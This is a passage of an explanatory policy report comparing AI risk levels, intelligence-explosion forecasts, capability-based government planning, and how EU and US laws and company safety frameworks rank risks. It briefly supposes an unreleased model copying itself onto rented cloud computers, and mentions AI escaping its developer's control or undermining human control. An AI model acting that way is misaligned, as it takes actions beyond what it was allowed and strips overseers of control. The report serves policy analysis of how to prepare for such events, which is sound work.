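- If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as it stays there.

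Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about 18 months of full automation.

At that speed, AI could pass through a level before governments had responded to it. If getting from Level 4 to Level 5 would take three years at today's pace, it would take less than four months at ten times that pace. Chan and colleagues expect some legal, institutional and physical safeguards to take years to establish. Developers also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so officials might not learn that a system had reached Level 4 until it was already helping to build its successor.

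Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary, and several things could prevent or slow it. Nobody yet knows whether the computing power for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If it does, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Training time could also slow one, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, although models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts. By September 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the point where an explosion would begin.

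Even an intelligence explosion might not produce every Level 5 risk at once. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman at most other tasks, which would give people more time to respond. A generally superhuman system would still have to wait for scientific experiments, specialised materials and regulators before it could transform the physical world. AI could therefore reach a level well before the harms that Morris and colleagues associate with that level occur.

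Other forecasts are much slower. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no firm view. The survey also predates the agents of 2026, and the same people might give earlier dates now.

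Even forecasters who expect fast progress often change their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Within months, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group called its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Changing forecasts to fit new evidence is reasonable, but shifts of this size matter for planning. If the Level 5 risk in the invented example arrived three to five years later, the latest start would move from two years ago to between one and three years from now.

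Averaging such forecasts can also mislead planners. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will reach Level 5 in three years or in 30. The average is 16.5 years, which suggests that an eight-year project could wait eight and a half years to start. But if the faster forecast is right, Level 5 will arrive long before the work begins. Whether to begin now depends on how the drawbacks of starting too early compare with the harm from starting too late, and that harm is greater when it is irreversible.

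Another response is to slow AI down rather than prepare faster. Amodei wanted a slower pace "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he worried AI's contribution to its own development could outpace the ability of developers and regulators to understand and control it. In the timing example, delaying Level 5 from six years to eight would let the inspections be ready in time. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks is far shorter, so pacing would have to go much further and include other companies to close a two-year gap.

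### Planning without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments plan around the capabilities they would need in a crisis rather than around which crisis is most likely. This approach, called capability-based planning, is common in defence and disaster relief. For example, suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down, all without knowing how likely the event is.

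The method starts with scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type of risk, Mengesha and colleagues vary three features. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the AI, and whether a human approves the decisive step.

They then list 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. Raters judge whether a capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whichever rule suits its priorities:

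| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It has a major effect on the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps, and costs the state only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. If that result held up, governments could start on both before agreeing how much weight to give extinction. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which mobilising institutions met in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system.

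The pilot also suggested that partial preparation might achieve little against loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Biological scenarios required few, and existing institutions could handle more of the work. This is a reason to start preparing early for loss of control even if it is expected later, as with the inspections in the timing example.

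Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as illustrations. They made the ratings themselves, with no more than two for each capability, and a full exercise would need thousands of expert judgements. Governments can still follow two of their recommendations, which need few resources. They can decide in advance which body will lead in each type of crisis, and check that they have working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Like incident reporting, these steps would be useful against many different risks.

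Capability-based planning doesn't entirely avoid probabilities, because when every scenario has equal weight, the results depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so a skill useful only against terrorists could have counted in 80% of them. The method also doesn't specify when to begin or how to divide a budget. Because Mengesha and colleagues chose four types of acute crisis, their scenarios can't be used to decide whether a government should spend its next million pounds on containing rogue AI or on helping the victims of sexual deepfakes.

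RAND, an American research institute, takes a similar position on uncertainty. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises RAND as advising the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, for instance by developing ways to verify future agreements and planning for emergencies. Such options are attractive when they are cheap, but an expensive one, such as a large inspection service that might never have a treaty to enforce, is worth funding only if the danger is likely or severe enough. Officials would therefore still need at least a rough estimate of expected harm.

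## What do laws and company safety policies use to rank risks?

No major AI law in the European Union or the United States ranks systems by levels of AGI. Lawmakers use simpler measures, such as how much computing went into a model, how many people a disaster might kill and how much money the developer earns. American defence law refers to AGI but does not define it. AI companies test for particular dangerous skills.

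### AGI in American defence law

In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act for fiscal 2026 that covers AGI. Section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials and officers. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast AI's progress, study rivals' pursuit of AGI, and assess how people could override the military's AI systems. The Pentagon must publish an unclassified report on the findings by 31 January 2027.

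The act doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out. This matters less for a planning committee than it would for a law that imposes duties on companies, because planners can prepare for several kinds of system at once. But the members could easily disagree about whether an existing model already "approaches" AGI. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have named a similar body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The enacted section mentions AGI in the committee's duties but not in its name.

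In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an amendment to the next defence bill that comes much closer to the graded definition. The amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) would have the Pentagon maintain internal definitions of "tiers of artificial general intelligence". The tiers would emphasise the abilities that matter most for national security, such as weapons design, hacking, strategic deception and AI research. Officials would use the tiers to decide what intelligence to collect and what to buy.

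Tiers like these would probably do little to keep attention on near-term risks. The amendment doesn't require the Pentagon to consider discrimination or job losses, and the public might never see the definitions. It also defines AGI partly by dangerous skills, listing weapons and offensive hacking among the fields in which a system must match human experts. An AI that matched experts in law, medicine and teaching might not qualify if it lacked knowledge of weapons.

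### The White House and "Super Intelligence"

Federal policy on AI risk has centred on cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the act places its AI subtitle within the title on cyberspace. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also focused on cyberattacks. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asked developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

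In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework for these voluntary reviews, which was still confidential. Without the framework, outsiders couldn't check which dangers the reviewers put first or how they decided that a model was dangerous.

Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), developers agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The accord doesn't single out biased decisions, fraud or job losses as dangers.

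On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In the graded definition, only the top level is called superintelligence. If agencies apply the order literally, the term will cover even spam filters, and it will be useless for distinguishing dangerous systems from harmless ones unless the federal definition restores a narrower meaning.

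### Why an AGI level would be hard to write into law

A legal definition must meet more requirements than a scientific one, because companies must be able to tell whether they are breaking the law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) draws six requirements from European and American legal principles and good legislative practice. He applies them to definitions of AI in general and finds most of them far too broad and vague, particularly those that compare machines with human intelligence. The table applies the same requirements to a general AGI level and to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

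| Requirement | AGI level | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover harmless systems | Poor: broad ability isn't always dangerous | Poor: some large models are harmless |
| Doesn't miss dangerous systems | Poor: misses specialised ones | Poor: misses small ones |
| Precise | Poor without an agreed benchmark | Good |
| Understandable | Fairly good | Poor for most people |
| Easy to apply | Poor: needs tests on many skilled adults | Good: developers can estimate it before training |
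| Survives technical progress | Fairly good | Poor: the right number changes |

Neither compute nor performance level is a good guide to danger, but a court could settle a dispute about compute from a developer's records, while experts could argue for years about whether a model outperforms half of skilled adults on "most" tasks. Some safeguards also have to begin before training, when a developer would have difficulty predicting its model's level.

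Schuett recommends that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and then regulate whatever causes it. The cause could be a technical method, a use such as facial recognition, or an ability such as moving objects in the physical world. Existing laws partly follow this approach, but which developers must comply depends on compute and revenue.

### Computing power, deaths and revenue

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

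The law defines systemic risk broadly to include widespread effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as long as they come from the abilities of the most advanced models. In July 2025, the Commission published a narrower code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over which ones to pursue.

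For each of the four risks, the code requires a developer to define measurable tiers based mainly on what its model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Each set of tiers measures one kind of danger, so a model could be in a high tier for cyberattacks and a low one for biological weapons.

American states have added deaths, financial losses and revenue to the criteria:

| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | Harm |
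|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Not used | Systemic risk, with no fixed number of deaths or losses |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million for the strictest duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million | The same as California since amendments in 2026; 100 people in the original version |

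Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue as a criterion for which developers it covers. *The Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, refers to "catastrophic risks" in its definitions.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Its threshold of fifty deaths is far below the tens of thousands in Shevlane and colleagues' definition of an extreme risk. The law therefore covers extinction as the worst case in a much wider category, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction can support it for different reasons.

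The law counts deaths or losses only if they come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. The gradual damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would mostly fall outside the law for the same reason.

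Compute thresholds also become less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given skill falls to a third each year, a skill that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁵ in two years. A model with that skill would be over California's threshold now but under it in two years, though no less dangerous. California requires officials to review the definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to change them.

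A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, though it is a reasonable measure of whether the company can afford the paperwork. A start-up that earns $20 million a year could train a model as powerful as a large company's if investors paid for the computers. California's law would require such a start-up to report incidents, among other duties, but not to publish a full safety plan.

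### Separate laws for present harms

Laws on present harms usually regulate what people do with AI, however capable the system is. For example, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Both rules apply whichever model made the deepfake.

The AI Act also has rules based on use. It bans some uses and classes systems for purposes such as hiring, lending and education as "high-risk", which means they have to meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The high-risk duties were due to begin the same day, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of these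 uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay is weaker evidence for the distraction hypothesis than it looks. Rules for the most advanced models went ahead while protection against biased hiring software fell at least 16 months behind, but the Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and because it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Neither reason depends on fear of extinction. The amending law also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026, so European lawmakers hadn't lost interest in every present harm. Data-protection and discrimination laws still apply during the delay.

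California's record is also hard to fit to the hypothesis. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and then vetoed a bill that would have limited automated decisions to discipline or fire workers, nearly reversing his choices of the year before. In 2026 California adopted a law on firing decisions that employers leave entirely to AI. A government trading one concern against the other would probably have been more consistent. Cost, lobbying and the wording of each bill may explain these decisions better.

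Enthusiasm for AI may distract lawmakers from near-term risks more than fear of extinction does. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state committees that advise on AI policy. The committees acknowledged risks but consistently gave more weight to benefits across different parts of the economy. Their discussions of risk were often brief and vague, and treated each danger in isolation. The reports don't show how legislators voted, and Migineishvili and colleagues judged them against the concerns of academic researchers, who have their own priorities.

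### Company capability thresholds

AI companies have their own policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. These policies rely on capability thresholds, each of which is the level of a particular dangerous skill beyond which a model needs those safeguards. The table lists the main skills that three leading companies have tracked.

| Company | Dangerous skills | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Making chemical and biological weapons; automating AI research | AI Safety Levels, revised in 2026 |
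| OpenAI | Making biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Making weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; automating AI research; undermining human control | Critical capability levels |

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in September 2023, modelling them on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Morris and colleagues hoped to link some of the tests for their AGI levels to this scheme, but the same system can be at the bottom of one scale and the top of the other. Anthropic's original policy put a program that only plays chess at the lowest safety level because it poses no meaningful catastrophic risk, while Morris and colleagues rate Stockfish, a chess program, as Superhuman, their highest level for narrow systems.

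The safety levels have affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its third level because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon. Uncertainty about a model's level of AGI is harder to act on, because a developer that isn't sure whether its model is Level 2 or Level 3 still doesn't know which safeguard to add.

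Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. The company dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This addresses the worry that a careful company would stop while a careless one carried on, but crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it used to.

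The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open up new routes. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking without having to decide whether it was AGI.

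OpenAI deliberately leaves most present harms out of the framework. It tracks a skill only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without the model, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Widespread sexual deepfakes would not meet this definition, and gradual job losses would probably not count as immediate or irreversible, because governments could respond. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and handles it through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

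Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The September 2025 version includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped, and misaligned systems that might undermine human control. The framework doesn't use the levels of AGI that Google DeepMind's own researchers had proposed. The choice is consistent with Shah and colleagues' view that different harms depend on different capabilities.

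All three policies therefore cover misuse and some forms of misalignment, but not structural risks such as mass unemployment. They leave bias, fraud and emotional reliance to other company rules, which don't usually delay a model's release. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs many of its own tests and interprets the results.

### Should policy follow specific skills?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to take a similar approach and stop basing policy on AGI. They argue that AI's abilities won't all arrive together, so there is no clear finish line at which developers have achieved AGI. A model may become a threat to national security while it is still bad at many ordinary tasks. They would base policy on three skills:

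- highly sophisticated cyberattacks;
- virology at the level of an expert;
- AI research without human help.

Dan Hendrycks helped create the AGI score out of 100 later the same year. The two positions are compatible, since a score can measure progress without triggering any law. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for systems vastly better than people at almost everything, and think such systems would most likely come from AI that improves itself.

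Part of their objection doesn't apply to the graded definition. They complain that a dangerous system might not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car, but Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks. Their levels also don't require a single threshold for AGI. The rest of the objection still holds, because a model can have expert-level skill in virology at any general level from 1 upwards.

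A list of skills has drawbacks too. It covers only the dangers that its authors thought of, and this one omits manipulation, which the EU's code includes. "Highly sophisticated" is no more precise than "AGI" until somebody designs a test for it. Some risks also come from many moderate skills combined. A model that is fairly good at planning, persuasion and accounting could replace many office workers without approaching any of the three thresholds.

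American policymakers have heard the case for both approaches. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI and national security. The Future of Life Institute funded and co-hosted the meeting. A background paper for it, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), lists Morris and colleagues' levels. But the report itself suggests that agencies define thresholds for policy, such as the ability to automate much of research and development, to work independently for long periods, or to contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

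Like Morris and colleagues, participants broadly agreed that the risks don't depend on reaching a single milestone. But they wanted thresholds tied to strategic effects and thought many existing benchmarks measured those effects poorly.

The meeting shows that the levels can reach policymakers, but not that the levels make policymakers pay more attention to nearer risks. None of the Federation of American Scientists' six policy options deals with biased decisions, deepfakes or lost jobs. The event was about national security, so participants might have ignored those harms whichever definition of AGI they had read.

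### Two proposals for risk tiers

Other proposals also use scales, but the scales measure different things. To compare them, suppose a company trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, which makes it Competent AGI (Level 2). It hacks better than 99% of professionals and can work for days without supervision, but it has only a student's knowledge of virology and can't do AI research alone.

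In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed that governments count how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audit |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an estimate that limits the risk of major harm |
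| 3 | All three (AGI) | Official approval of a safety plan | Mathematical proof that people can control the system |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Banned until countries agree otherwise | The same |

The institute places AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it was general but often wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, is in Tier 2.

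The hacking model is autonomous and general. It belongs in Tier 2 because it doesn't match experts across a broad range of tasks, as a general system must to count as highly intelligent. Unlike a level of AGI, the tier determines what the developer should do and reflects the model's ability to work alone. Including that ability is a considerable advantage after the incidents of 2026, which all involved agents working with few checks.

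But the tier doesn't depend on how well a model hacks. A model with the same breadth and independence that was bad at hacking would also be in Tier 2. If the hacking model became an expert lawyer, doctor and translator, it could move up to Tier 3 without getting better at hacking. Tier 3 requires a proof that nobody can yet supply for a large neural network, so for now the requirement would amount to a ban on AGI. The Future of Life Institute hopes that AI will learn to write software whose safety people can prove.

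*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI models into tiers by expected harm. The paper came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Schuett is one of its 15 authors. A regulator or company would estimate how likely and how severe a model's harms are, then place the model in a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". Each tier would have safeguards decided in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance isn't.

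Caputo and colleagues think capability tests are a useful start but can miss dangers when a model's skills are uneven. Such tests also give only a minimum, since a more skilled tester might get more out of the same model. And they don't measure what happens after release, which depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The hacking model would have the same AGI level whether only vetted security teams could use it or anyone could download it, but it might be acceptable only in the first case.

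Hacking is one of the easier risks to rate this way. Security specialists already collect reports of attacks, and small attacks on weak systems will probably come before large ones on strong systems, so analysts can correct their estimates along the way. Loss of control is much harder to rate because the possible outcomes vary so much. When nobody can produce a useful number, Caputo and colleagues would rely on scenarios, or on capability tests if scenarios don't work either.

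They also consider damage to fundamental rights inherently difficult to quantify, which could put present harms at a disadvantage. If an official report gives a probability for a cyberattack but only describes discrimination in a paragraph, the cyberattack may look more serious simply because it has a number. Migineishvili and colleagues cite legal research that raises a similar concern about risk regulation in general.

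The table shows how the different schemes would treat the hacking model.

| Scheme | Rating | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Level 2 | Nothing automatic; Morris and colleagues expect mainly misuse and errors |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Below the compute threshold | Nothing |
| OpenAI's framework | At least High for hacking | Safeguards before release |
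| Future of Life Institute | Tier 2 | Registration and an approved estimate of risk |
| Caputo and colleagues | Depends on users and defences | Safeguards set in advance for that tier |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Dangerous in one of three skills | Checks on users, monitoring and no public release of the weights |

California's law would not cover the model, however well it hacked. OpenAI's framework and *Superintelligence Strategy* identify the danger most directly because they test for hacking ability. They would not flag an otherwise identical model that couldn't hack, whereas the levels of AGI, the AI Act's compute threshold and the Future of Life Institute's tiers would treat the two models alike.

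A simple program that screens job applications is treated in almost the opposite way. It has none of the dangerous skills that AI companies track. It is also weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the Future of Life Institute's scheme would put it in Tier 0, with no requirements. Yet it could wrongly reject thousands of qualified people. Of the schemes in the table, only the AI Act has rules written for such a program, and companies won't have to follow them until December 2027.
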